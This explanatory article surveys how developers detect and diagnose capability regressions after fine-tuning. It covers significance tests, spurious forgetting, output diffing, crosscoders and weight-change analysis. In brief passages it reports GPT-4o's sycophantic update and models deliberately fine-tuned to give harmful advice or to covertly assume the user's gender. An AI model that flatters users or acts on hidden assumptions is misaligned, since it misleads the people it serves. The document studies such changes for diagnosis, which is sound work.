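# Model diffing to diagnose capability regressions after fine-tuning

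## Fine-tuning, lost skills and the idea of comparing two models

Fine-tuning is further training after a language model's main training, usually to make it a better assistant or to suit it to a particular job. It changes the weights that all the model's earlier skills depend on, so improving one skill can weaken another. Model diffing compares the model before and after fine-tuning, mainly by examining its internals, to find out what changed. It is part of interpretability, the branch of machine learning research that studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs.

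In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) recorded a plain example of such a loss. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open Meta model with eight billion weights, on pairs of better and worse answers to the same request.

| Test | Content | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 open-ended requests; win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, corrected for answer length | 26.0% | 44.7% |
| GSM8K | Grade-school maths word problems | 68.69% | 50.72% |
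| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 67.06% | 65.63% |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 51.66% | 60.70% |
| Average | GSM8K, MMLU, TruthfulQA and three further tests | 66.89% | 65.25% |

The model became a much better chat assistant by this measure, but its school mathematics score fell 18 points. The six-test average fell by less than two points, partly because the gain on TruthfulQA offset half the loss in mathematics.

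Meng and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the choice of training data, the training settings, or a mismatch in the chat template (the markup that separates the user's words from the assistant's), but they do not decide between these. They also cite an explanation from earlier work. Training on pairs of good and bad answers can widen the gap in likelihood between the two without making the good answer more likely. This may be especially harmful in mathematics, where changing one token turns 2 + 2 = 4 into 2 + 2 = 5. The SimPO method is probably not the only cause, since the same model scored 49.81% on GSM8K after training with DPO, an older method. It scored 64.59% after training with ORPO, which keeps an ordinary imitation term in its objective.

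### Regression, forgetting and behaviour shift

A capability regression occurs when a model does measurably worse at a skill after a training stage than before it, as in the GSM8K drop. The term applies regardless of what caused the decline.

Averages are a poor way to look for regressions because gains can cancel out losses. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts the questions that a model answered correctly before a post-training stage and wrongly after it, and separately counts those that changed from wrong to right. If a model forgets one US president and learns another, its accuracy doesn't change, but a user who asks about the first is worse off.

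Catastrophic forgetting means that training on new material overwrites what earlier training had stored, often across many skills at once. Research on continual learning, in which a network learns tasks one after another, gave good reason to expect it from fine-tuning. Harmon and colleagues used 12 public benchmarks to compare almost 30 models with the versions they were trained from, and found much less forgetting than that research suggests. Losses were low to moderate in most current training recipes. In models tuned to follow instructions, the larger losses were on questions about culture and factual knowledge.

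Even these figures may overstate what the models lost, because a model can answer wrongly when the question no longer elicits knowledge it still has. Harmon and colleagues describe a coding model that, when asked to name a US president, may answer and then continue into code that contains other answers, making it hard for a grader to tell which one to mark. Including a few worked examples in the prompt reduces the problem, which would be unlikely if the training had erased the fact.

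An unintended behaviour shift is a change in how a model acts that its developer did not want, and it need not lower any score. In spring 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and the new version became sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* announced that the company had withdrawn the update and noted that desirable qualities, such as being supportive, can have unintended side effects. In a longer account, OpenAI attributed the shift to several changes that together had weakened the main reward signal keeping sycophancy in check. One likely contributor was user feedback, which can favour agreeable replies. The company's offline evaluations and its trials with a small number of users had generally looked good. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was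 letting those results overrule the impressions of people who had tried the model by hand.

### The stages of training

In pretraining, a developer trains a network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Hugging Face's post *SmolLM3* (2025) describes how the company built an open model with three billion weights. The company pretrained the model on 11.2 trillion tokens of web pages, code and mathematics. In two shorter rounds, which it calls mid-training, it then trained the model on 100 billion tokens to increase the length of text the model can handle, and then on about 140 billion tokens of worked reasoning.

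Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The developer collects example conversations and trains the model to reproduce the assistant's side of them. Hugging Face used 1.8 billion tokens of such examples and trained on them four times.

Preference tuning uses comparisons between answers instead of single models to imitate. Its methods differ in how they turn a comparison into a training signal:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a separate reward model to human preferences and then trains the language model to score highly on it.
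- Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred answer against the rejected one, both relative to a frozen copy of the starting model.
- SimPO drops the frozen copy too: it compares the average log-probability per token of the two answers and pushes the difference above a fixed margin.

Meng and colleagues' results give little support to the idea that SimPO lost arithmetic because it has no frozen copy tying the new model to the old one. DPO has the frozen copy and did slightly worse on GSM8K. SimPO, with a small learning rate and varied data, also stayed fairly close to its starting point by their measure of overall drift, so staying close overall evidently does not protect every skill.

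Many developers add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the result, and training reinforces the attempts that pass. Lambert, who teaches a course on RLHF and worked on the Tülu 3 models, recalled in a question-and-answer session that this training taught them mathematics without harming their other abilities, but he gave no figures. Harmon and colleagues saw so little difference in forgetting between reinforcement learning and SFT on reasoning examples that they reported the two together.

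A regression can surface at a later stage of training than the one that caused it. After preference tuning, Hugging Face's SmolLM3 had improved in mathematics, coding and chat but did worse on RULER, a test of how well models handle very long texts. Hugging Face traced the decline to the reasoning training two stages earlier. It added that preference tuning may have contributed, because the data for that stage contained nothing longer than 24,000 tokens. The company recovered the lost score by averaging the model's weights with those of an earlier checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training). It diagnosed and fixed the regression without examining the model's internals.

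### What there is to compare inside a model

Most current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, each activation has 2,304 entries and there are 26 layers, so a ten-word sentence produces several hundred thousand numbers.

The residual stream is the running total that carries information from layer to layer. Each layer reads the total and adds its own output. If layer 5 adds the information that the text is in French, layer 20 can still read it, provided no layer in between has cancelled it.

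A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Researchers usually assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. If one direction corresponds to French, for example, French sentences would produce activations that lie further along it than English sentences do, and the distance along it would measure how strongly the network represents French.

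A network seems to represent far more features than its vectors have entries. According to the superposition hypothesis, this is possible because the directions that represent features need not be at right angles. For example, three directions can lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, and as long as two features rarely occur together, the network can separate them with only a little interference. As a result, no single entry of the vector has a clear meaning.

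A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that separates this mixture. It rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned set, for example "3 parts French text plus 1 part question". Researchers call each learned unit a latent. A latent approximates a feature, and researchers label it by reading the texts on which it is active and guessing what it stands for.

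Two further techniques test whether a direction or a layer affects the model's output. In activation patching, a researcher replaces activations in one run of a model with those from another run. If copying activations from "The capital of Italy is" into a run on "The capital of France is" changes the answer from Paris to Rome, the copied activations contained information about the country. To study a regression, the researcher would copy activations from the old model into the new one and check whether the right answers return. In steering, the researcher adds a direction to the activations or removes it. For example, adding the French direction should make the model start to write in French.

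Testing diagnostic methods like these requires cases with a known answer. Researchers create such cases by fine-tuning a model to have a particular behaviour, and call the result a model organism. For example, they might train a model to give wrong boiling points without changing its other behaviour, then ask a colleague to find the fault.

### Where the term "model diffing" comes from

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) contains an early printed use of the term "model diffing". Hubinger described it as a project of the Clarity team, the interpretability team that Olah then led at OpenAI. The goal was to compare models systematically and state their differences in terms of high-level concepts. The team also played what it called the auditing game, a forerunner of the work with model organisms. One researcher altered an image classifier, perhaps to label pictures containing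 both a dog and a cat as rifles, and another had to find the alteration using only interpretability tools, without looking at the errors.

The comparison with software appeared in print later, in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), a research note that Anthropic published in October 2024 with Olah among its authors. Programmers usually review a change by reading the diff, a list of the lines that differ from the previous version, rather than the whole program. Lindsey and colleagues proposed reviewing the safety of models in the same way, by concentrating on what had changed since an earlier version. They credited the Clarity team with posing the problem in 2018, and introduced the crosscoder, an SAE trained on two models at once, in which every latent has one direction for each model. A latent whose direction is close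 to zero in one of the models is called a model-only latent, and may represent something that fine-tuning added or removed.

Researchers hope that a diff will be easier to understand than a whole model mainly because fine-tuning is small in scale. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) argue that pretraining establishes a model's general knowledge and mechanisms, while fine-tuning takes far less computation and should therefore make limited changes. SmolLM3, for example, processed about 8 billion tokens in supervised fine-tuning, less than a thousandth as many as in pretraining. Earlier studies also suggested that fine-tuned models mostly reuse mechanisms they already had, though Minder and colleagues consider the evidence inconclusive. Lindsey and colleagues' first experiment also suggested that the changes are limited.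 They trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, and found only four to five thousand latents specific to each model.

This has several caveats. Lindsey and colleagues could not easily interpret most of the model-specific latents, and they asked readers to treat their note as preliminary. Minder and colleagues later showed that the training objective can make a shared latent look specific to one model. A small amount of training can also have a large effect, as the 18-point change on GSM8K shows.

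Minder and colleagues concentrate on latents that exist only in the chat model, which show what fine-tuning added, but a developer diagnosing a regression is looking for what was lost. The loss might appear as a latent that only the old model has. Alternatively, every latent might remain while later layers use them differently. Lindsey and colleagues did find a few thousand shared latents whose directions in the two models were barely related or even opposed. They suspected that the fine-tuned model was using an old concept in a new way, but did not follow this up.

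### Evaluation suites and data ablations

Developers already have two ways to investigate a regression. The first is an evaluation suite, a fixed collection of tests that they run on each version of a model. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook*, a guide to building language models, tells developers to set up evaluations "before everything else" in post-training. A suite shows whether a skill declined and by how much, and it also shows when if the developer has kept a checkpoint from each stage. Varying the prompts can partly distinguish lost knowledge from knowledge that the usual question fails to bring out. The second way, output diffing, compares the texts that two models produce on the same prompts, and it can partly make the same distinction. But a score is compatible with many causes, as Meng and colleagues' list of possible causes of the GSM8K drop shows, and a suite cannot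 detect a change that nobody wrote a test for.

A developer can test a cause directly with a data ablation, which means retraining the model without part of the training data and checking whether the effect disappears. If the model regains its arithmetic ability when one dataset is removed, that dataset was at least part of the cause. Hugging Face relied on ablations throughout, and chose its pretraining mixture by training trial models on 50 to 100 billion tokens before training on 11.2 trillion.

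Finding the data responsible for a regression by removing datasets and retraining can take many runs. SmolLM3's supervised stage combined 22 datasets, so leaving out each one in turn takes 22 training runs, and leaving out each pair takes another 231. Trial runs on less data need less compute, but a regression that depends on scale may not appear in them. Removing data also won't identify the cause if it is a training setting or a mismatched template. A successful ablation identifies the responsible data but doesn't show what those data did to the model, which matters if the developer wants to keep their benefits.

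Model diffing is useful for diagnosing regressions only if it reveals something that these two tools do not. That is a fairly demanding standard. For example, a developer can check the template explanation for Llama's lost arithmetic by rerunning GSM8K with the right template, without a crosscoder. Diffing would be worth doing if it could establish, before any retraining, that the mechanisms for arithmetic were intact but unused, if it could identify which of 22 datasets to remove first, or if it could detect a change like GPT-4o's sycophancy while the evaluations still looked good.

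## Confirming a regression from scores and outputs

A developer can confirm a regression from the two models' answers, without examining their internals. The developer needs to know whether the drop in score is larger than chance would produce, whether the test itself caused it, and whether the model has lost the skill or just stopped showing it.

### Whether the drop is larger than chance

Suppose a model answers 72% of 1,000 test questions correctly before fine-tuning and 70% afterwards. If the two runs were independent samples, the standard error of the difference, which is roughly the size of gap that chance alone tends to produce, would be

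√(0.72 × 0.28 / 1,000 + 0.70 × 0.30 / 1,000) ≈ 0.020

or about 2 points. The drop is only one standard error, so on this reckoning it's well within the noise.

The runs are not independent, though, because both models answered the same questions, and a question that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. In 1947 the statistician McNemar showed that only the questions on which the two disagree matter. Suppose that 60 answers went from right to wrong and 40 from wrong to right. If the models were equally good, each changed answer would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. McNemar's test gives

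z = (60 − 40) / √(60 + 40) = 2

which is twice the standard error instead of once. The exact coin-toss calculation puts the chance of 60 or more losses in 100 changes at about 2.8%, or 5.7% if the developer would have been equally interested in a gain. So this is moderate evidence of a real decline, from the same scores that looked like noise.

The strength of the evidence also depends on how many answers changed. If 210 answers had become wrong and 190 had become right, the score would still have dropped by 2 points, but z would be only 1. With 25 losses and 5 gains, the drop would be the same, but z would be about 3.7. A developer who keeps only the two percentages can't tell these cases apart.

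Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend the exact one-sided form of this test and supply code for a widely used evaluation program. They tried it on compressed models, mostly quantised ones, which store or compute numbers at lower precision to save memory and time. On a suite of 25,282 questions, one compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.79 points below the original. According to the test, chance would produce such a result about once in 59,000 times. They did not test fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning probably changes more answers than compression does, and if so, a developer needs more questions to detect a drop of the same size.

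Running many tests also makes false alarms more likely. A developer who runs 20 benchmarks and flags every decline with a p-value below 5% should expect one false alarm on average, even if performance hasn't changed. Kübler and colleagues offer three ways to combine benchmarks into one decision. Pooling all the questions works best when the decline is spread across tasks. Their "max drop" test takes the benchmark with the most significant decline and simulates how often chance would produce one that significant somewhere in the suite. It suits a loss confined to one skill, like Llama's loss of arithmetic. Fisher's method, which combines the separate p-values, falls between the two.

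Even an unchanged model doesn't always repeat its answers. When Kübler and colleagues ran the same model twice with the same settings, 1.3% of the answers changed between right and wrong. With different hardware or serving software, up to 2.8% changed. The changes nearly cancelled out, so the overall score never moved by more than 0.14 points. Answers change because computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total.

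Multiple-choice tests add lucky guesses. Harmon and colleagues, who count lost and gained answers separately, subtract the changes that guessing would produce. They assume that a model either knows an answer or picks at random, and that its guesses before and after training are independent. With four options per question, the expected share of answers that go from right to wrong by luck is

(1 − 0.72) / 3 × (1 − 0.70) = 0.028

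in the example above. That is 28 of the 1,000 questions, and the same number in the other direction. The correction leaves 32 real losses and 12 real gains, and the difference is still 20. The assumption of independent guesses is doubtful for two versions of one model, which may well favour the same wrong option, so the correction may remove too much.

These calculations compare two particular checkpoints, so they don't account for variation between training runs. A second fine-tuning run on the same data with a different random seed might show a larger or smaller drop. If the drop is small and repairing it would be expensive, it's worth doing that second run first.

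### Drops that come from the test

A statistically significant drop in score can still be caused by an error in measurement. Kübler and colleagues found that a quantised Llama 3.3 70B scored 17.7%, against 57.2% for the original. The decline was much smaller when they spot-checked the same model in different serving software, so much of it did not come from the model. They concluded that the first program probably had a bug.

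With fine-tuned models, four settings commonly cause trouble:

- The chat template may not match the one the model trained on. A model that learned to answer after a particular marker may behave differently when the marker is missing, and a base model has usually never seen the marker at all.
- The grader may fail to recognise a correct answer. Harmon and colleagues found that code-reasoning models, when the options were numbers, would reply with the number instead of the letter. How much these models appeared to forget depended heavily on how the grader extracted the answer.
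- The length limit may cut off a model that now reasons at greater length before it answers. Harmon and colleagues allowed most models 32,000 tokens and found that enough.
- The sampling settings may differ between the runs, or add noise to both. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. At a temperature of only 0.3, about 20% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, changed between right and wrong in Kübler and colleagues' runs.

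Harmon and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6, so some of the forgetting they counted is probably sampling noise, though their correction for guessing should remove part of it. A developer can avoid this noise by setting the temperature to zero for both models or averaging several runs of each.

A format failure can indicate a real regression. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a model whose score for correct mathematics rose from 40.6% to 65.0% after fine-tuning, but which stopped following accompanying instructions, such as to write only in lowercase. In one case, it solved a polynomial problem correctly but wrote the remainder as a capital R. A strict grader would record a failure at mathematics, although the regression was in instruction following and needs a different repair.

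### Whether the skill is lost or only unexpressed

Even if the drop survives these checks, the skill may still be in the model. *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, 2024) offers an influential explanation. A language model has to infer from the prompt which task to perform, and Harmon and colleagues summarise the paper as finding that fine-tuning skews this inference rather than erasing the capability. For example, a model fine-tuned on nutrition questions might treat everything as a question about food. Something like this may have happened to a Qwen3-8B model in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*. The share of non-food queries that it acknowledged as such fell from 99.6% before nutrition training to 10.7% afterwards.

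If the explanation is right, a prompt that makes the task clearer or looks less like the fine-tuning data should restore the skill. This suggests three tests.

The easiest change to the prompt is to add a few worked examples, which helped with the coding model that answered and then went on to write code. Another is to rephrase the question or translate it. If the fine-tuning data were all in English, a question in French resembles them less, so fine-tuning may not affect the answer. The developer should also test the old model on the altered prompts, since a better prompt may raise both models' scores without narrowing the gap, and a model may simply be weaker in French.

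The third is brief relearning, in which the developer briefly trains the new model on a little of the old material and watches how fast the skill returns. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) used it in a controlled experiment in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They invented 200,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birthday, a university and an employer. They trained a model from scratch on statements about 100,000 of them, then taught it to answer questions about the same people. Finally, they trained it on questions about 20,000 people who were not in the earlier training data.

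Accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps of that last stage. So little training seemed unlikely to erase so many facts, so at each checkpoint Zheng and colleagues retrained a copy of the model on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. Copies taken during the first 150 steps answered almost all of the test questions correctly, and the copy taken at the end of the stage still answered 96% correctly. Because the facts were arbitrary, the model could not have inferred one person's birthday from another's, so it must have retained them. The 10% counts answers whose first token was right, while the 96% counts only answers that were right in full, so using the same measure for both would not narrow the gap.

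Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. They also reproduced an earlier result in which ten training examples, repeated ten times, lowered Llama 2 7B Chat's safety score on a set of harmful requests from 100% to 0%. Ten examples of refusals brought it back to about 99%.

The second result is weaker evidence of a hidden skill, because refusal is a general habit that ten examples might be enough to teach from scratch. Similarly, a model that does well at arithmetic after retraining on half of GSM8K may have relearned the method instead of recovering it. A developer can check by giving the same short training to a comparable model that never had the skill. If that model improves just as quickly, the developer can't tell from the test whether the original skill survived.

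Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found that a lost skill can return without further training on it. They fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, on new facts about invented people. Its recall of old facts collapsed before it had learned almost any of the new ones. Recall then recovered as the model learned the new facts, and later declined slowly. A score from a single checkpoint can therefore be badly misleading, because a developer who stopped training at the lowest point would report a severe loss that a longer run might have partly undone.

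When the new facts concerned real products and their manufacturers, recall of the old facts kept falling instead of recovering. But when Palit and colleagues removed a single direction from each weight update, most of the old facts came back, so the model had not lost them. The study used only one pretrained model, and the two kinds of new fact differed in other ways that might explain the result. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for fine-tuning on a narrower range of data. It reports that outputs change quickly and representations slowly, with a period in between when other prompts can still bring out the old skill.

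Successful elicitation is good evidence that a skill survived, and it needs no access to the model's activations. Failed elicitation is much weaker evidence that the skill was lost, because the developer may not have found the right prompt. Methods that examine the model's internals are more useful when elicitation fails.

### Comparing outputs without a test in mind

Output diffing can detect changes that no benchmark covers, because it works on ordinary prompts. Kempf and colleagues compared two automated forms of it in a 2026 study, *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*.

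In the first form, a language model does the reading:

1. For each prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash receives both replies and lists the ways in which they differ, such as "Model A is more verbose".
2. The program replaces the models' names with a placeholder, converts each description to a vector, and groups similar descriptions. The placeholder puts "A is more verbose" and "B is more verbose" in the same group.
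3. Gemini summarises each group as one hypothesis, for example "provides short and concise answers".
4. The program restores the names and assigns the hypothesis to whichever model most of the descriptions named. It drops the group if that model accounts for less than 65% of them.

The second form uses a third "reader" model, here Llama 3.3 70B, with an SAE trained on one of its layers. The program passes each prompt and reply through the reader and records which SAE latents are active on the reply. It then counts how often each latent is active on replies from each of the two models being compared, and keeps the latents with the largest differences. Gemini labels these latents from examples and turns them into hypotheses.

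This second form uses an SAE, but only to analyze finished text. It doesn't examine the internals of either model being compared, so it would work just as well on text written by two people.

Kempf and colleagues generated hypotheses from replies to 1,000 prompts taken from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, and checked them on 500 further prompts. For each hypothesis h and each pair of replies, a judge (Gemini 2.5 Flash again) decided which reply fitted the description better, or that neither did. The judge didn't know which model the hypothesis named, and the program shuffled the order of the replies. The verdict J is 1 if the judge picked the model that the hypothesis named, −1 if it picked the other, and 0 if the description did not apply. Over n pairs,

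frequency f(h) = (number of pairs with J ≠ 0) / n

accuracy acc(h) = (number of pairs with J = 1) / (number of pairs with J ≠ 0)

Frequency measures how often the behaviour appears, and accuracy measures how reliably it identifies the right model when it does. An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing.

Earlier work had combined frequency (f) and accuracy (acc) in a single score, equivalent to f × (2 × acc − 1). Kempf and colleagues object that this score can be the same for very different behaviours. A behaviour that appears in 10% of replies and always in the same model scores 0.1, as does one that applies to every reply but points to the right model only 55% of the time. The first kind is more useful to a developer looking for a rare but serious fault.

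They also had three language models rate each hypothesis from 1 to 5 on how interesting and how abstract it was, and recorded the share the judge accepted on the original 1,000 prompts.

They compared three pairs of models. The first was Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct and a version fine-tuned on risky financial advice, which is known to cause wider misbehaviour. The second was Gemma 2 9B and a version fine-tuned to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. The last was two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a stable one and a later preview, for which nobody outside Google knew what had changed. A selection of the hypotheses shows what the methods produce:

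| Model described | Form | Hypothesis, in short | Accuracy | Frequency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuned Qwen | LLM | Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100.0% | 3.4% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen | SAE | Gives harmful advice as a simple or overconfident solution | 96.5% | 17.2% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen | LLM | Gives much shorter answers | 94.2% | 82.6% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen | LLM | Invents facts | 71.3% | 39.1% |
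| Fine-tuned Gemma | LLM | Gives much shorter answers | 97.3% | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuned Gemma | LLM | Invents facts | 72.0% | 26.5% |
| Fine-tuned Gemma | SAE | Writes repetitive or nonsensical text | 88.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemini preview | LLM | Uses tables to organise information | 96.5% | 11.4% |
| Gemini preview | SAE | Uses more mathematical symbols and notation | 78.7% | 18.8% |

Both forms detected the harmful advice in Qwen, but only the first picked up that the answers had become much shorter. A simple count confirmed this, with the average falling from 495.8 tokens to 68.1. In the Gemini comparison, both detected the growing use of tables, and a direct text search showed a rise from 0.7% of replies to 13.9%. The SAE form tended to describe surface features, such as more pipe and hyphen characters, while the LLM form described their purpose. Accuracy and frequency were otherwise similar,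 and Kempf and colleagues concluded that the simpler LLM method remains a strong baseline.

Both forms were less accurate when the difference between models was subtle, as with the Gemini releases. Their average accuracy was above 87% on the two fine-tuned models, but on the Gemini releases it was 63% for the LLM form and 72% for the SAE form.

Neither form detected Gemma's assumption that the user is a woman. The fine-tuning had worked, since the assumption appeared on questions such as what to wear to a wedding. But Kempf and colleagues found that only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts were well suited to eliciting it. In 200 replies per model to each of those 57 prompts, both models assumed a female user less than 7% of the time, with no significant difference between them. A larger check, on 513 prompts chosen from almost 20,000, gave the same result. The judge was also unreliable here.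 It classified nearly identical advice about modest dress, "especially for women", once as an assumption about the user and once as neutral.

So the behaviour was almost absent from the texts, and no method that reads only those texts could have found it. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals might plausibly have revealed it, but they didn't try. Their study compared two output-based methods and did not test crosscoders. Despite its title, it provides no evidence on whether a language model reading outputs does as well as a comparison of internals.

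The Gemma comparison was more useful for finding capability regressions than the missing assumption suggests. Both methods reported that the fine-tuned model gave shorter answers and sometimes fell into repetition, and the LLM form also reported that it made up facts. These side effects were unplanned, and a developer would want to know about them. Shorter answers alone can lower a mathematics score if the model no longer writes out its working.

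A developer who already has a failing benchmark can use its questions instead of WildChat, perhaps starting with those whose answers went from right to wrong. Kempf and colleagues did not test this, but they say that prompts chosen for a purpose should make the method more sensitive. They advise checking important hypotheses by hand. Gemini 2.5 Flash described the differences, wrote the hypotheses and judged them, so it may miss the same thing at every stage. Their evaluation also does not show how many real differences both methods missed.

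### Differences in what the models predict

A reply shows only the words a model chose. If the developer can also obtain the probability each model gives to a word, they can compare the models on text that neither model wrote. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) presents a way to find the kinds of text that one model predicts better than the other.

The researchers took about 80 million words from web pages, books, code, academic papers and Wikipedia. They represented each word as a vector of 770 numbers, made up of 768 from a separate language model that encoded the word in its context, and the probabilities that the two models being compared assigned to the word. They trained an SAE with 3,000 latents on these vectors, giving the two probabilities extra weight so that the latents would reflect them. For each latent, they collected the words that activated it most strongly, and they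 kept the groups on which one model was clearly better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled these groups, and the researchers corrected or discarded poor labels.

Perplexity is the standard measure of how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. Llama 2 7B had a perplexity of 9.9 per word on this collection and its chat version 13.9, so by this measure post-training had made prediction considerably worse. But the chat version was better at predicting 17 of the 26 distinct groups that BehaviorBox found. These included conversational phrases, web markup and some features of narrative style. The base model was better at predicting source attributions and the formatting of archives.

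The number of groups doesn't measure the size of the loss. BehaviorBox keeps only coherent groups with a large gap, so a small decline spread over millions of ordinary words would raise the perplexity without producing a group. Tjuatja and Neubig suggest that some perplexity gaps consist of such noisy differences. The method is therefore better at finding a specific loss than at explaining a general one. It also finds differences in word prediction, and a developer would still need to show that these affect a task. Tjuatja and Neubig partly addressed this by comparing freely generated text from two 13-billion-parameter base models, Llama 2 and OLMo 2. Of eight strings that BehaviorBox had associated with one model or the other, six appeared significantly more often in the expected model's text.

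Word probabilities can also expose a regression that ordinary suites don't measure. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models predict what people do in psychology experiments. Their dataset, Psych-201, contains almost 26 million responses from 208,021 participants, written out as text with the instructions each participant saw. In one experiment, people see real and invented compound words, such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk", and press a key to say whether each one exists. The model reads the transcript up to each response and is scored on the probability it gives to the key the person pressed, even when the person was wrong.

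In the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families, the base model predicted people better than its post-trained version in almost every comparison. The average gap was 0.11 standard deviations for instruction tuning, 0.14 for reasoning training and 0.07 for training on images. These gaps are small, but for instruction-tuned Qwen models the gap grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept improving.

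Overconfidence can't be the only reason post-trained models match human behaviour less well. If the models had only become more confident, they would give too little probability to the variety in human behaviour, but their most likely answer should still match people's choices as often as before. Binz and colleagues found that it matched less often, with the largest decline in experiments on language and reasoning. They suggest that training for correct answers overwrites the human biases that a base model learned from text.

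Whether this is damage depends on what the model is for. The developer of a mathematics assistant presumably wants it to reason better than people do, but a researcher who uses a model to simulate survey respondents or students has lost something useful. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) cites this loss as a reason for fine-tuning fourteen base models instead of their post-trained versions. Further training does not always cause the loss. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on an earlier and smaller version of the dataset, predicted people better than its base model, by 0.28 standard deviations on tasks it had not trained on.

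## Locating the change in weights, layers and representations

If neither better prompts nor brief relearning restores a skill, the developer can look for the damage inside the new model. The easiest methods are to measure how much each layer's weights changed, to put some of the old weights back and rerun the failing test, and to copy activations from the old model into the new one as it runs. None of these needs an SAE or a crosscoder. Each takes more work than the one before and can give a more specific answer.

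### Measuring the change in the weights

The developer subtracts the old weights from the new ones, one matrix at a time. If ΔW is the change in a matrix W, its relative size is

‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖

where the bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The change also has a rank, which is the number of independent directions in which it acts. A change of rank one responds to a single direction in the incoming activation and adds a single direction to the output. Rounding gives almost any real change full rank, so in practice the developer counts how many directions account for most of it, say 90% of the squared norm.

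Measuring how much each weight matrix changed requires the two checkpoints but no prompts. The resulting table, with one row per matrix, might show that layers 10 to 15 changed twice as much as the others. This wouldn't establish that those layers caused the regression, because the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. Take a square matrix with 2,304 inputs and outputs, the width of Gemma 2 2B, and a change with a Frobenius norm of 1. If the change has rank one, an activation of length 1 along its input direction shifts the output by 1. If the same norm is spread evenly over all 2,304 directions, the shift is only 1/√2,304, or about 0.02. The rank-one change also has no effect on activations at right angles to its input direction, so it could ruin one skill and leave the others intact.

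This seems to happen in practice, since Palit and colleagues restored facts by removing one direction from each weight update. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *When Thinking Backfires* that weight-based methods of predicting forgetting have received less attention because even small changes to the weights can have large effects.

The rank of a weight change can also be misleading, because the fine-tuning method may limit it. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model by freezing its original weights and training a low-rank addition to them. If the developer chose a rank of 8, the change to each matrix will have a rank of at most 8, whatever the model learned or lost.

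Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundstrom-Imanov (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning*, reports how much each type of weight matrix changed in ten open models and concludes that the middle layers are the most prone to forgetting. The design gives little reason to trust these figures. The paper also reports fine-tuning ten closed models, including Claude Mythos 5, on three tasks in sequence, without explaining how an outside researcher could have done this. One table lists Llama 4 Scout's coding score as 35.1% after the second training stage, while another lists the same score after the third.

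A more ambitious use of the weights is to predict which facts a training run will damage. Small weight changes affect an answer roughly in proportion to their size, so a few small nudges might be enough to measure how sensitive each fact is. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tested this on models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They measured each fact by its margin, the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the best wrong one, and counted the fact as forgotten if the margin fell below zero. At their main learning rate, the sensitivities predicted the effect of new nudges with a correlation of at least 0.974. But five preregistered predictions of actual forgetting all failed. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than any they had checked the method on.

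Su and Zhang did better when they aimed only to identify safe facts. For each fact, they compared two numbers available before the test runs: a, roughly the smallest margin the fact reaches during a reference run, and R, which measures how much the fact's sensitivity changes over that run, on the same scale as a. Their full bound can certify a fact only if R is less than a. The certified facts survived all 34,256 checks in new runs, but they made up only 23.8% of the facts the model had kept in the reference run. A looser bound that ignored R certified 81% but failed in 14 of 112 experimental conditions, always on facts where R was at least as large as a.

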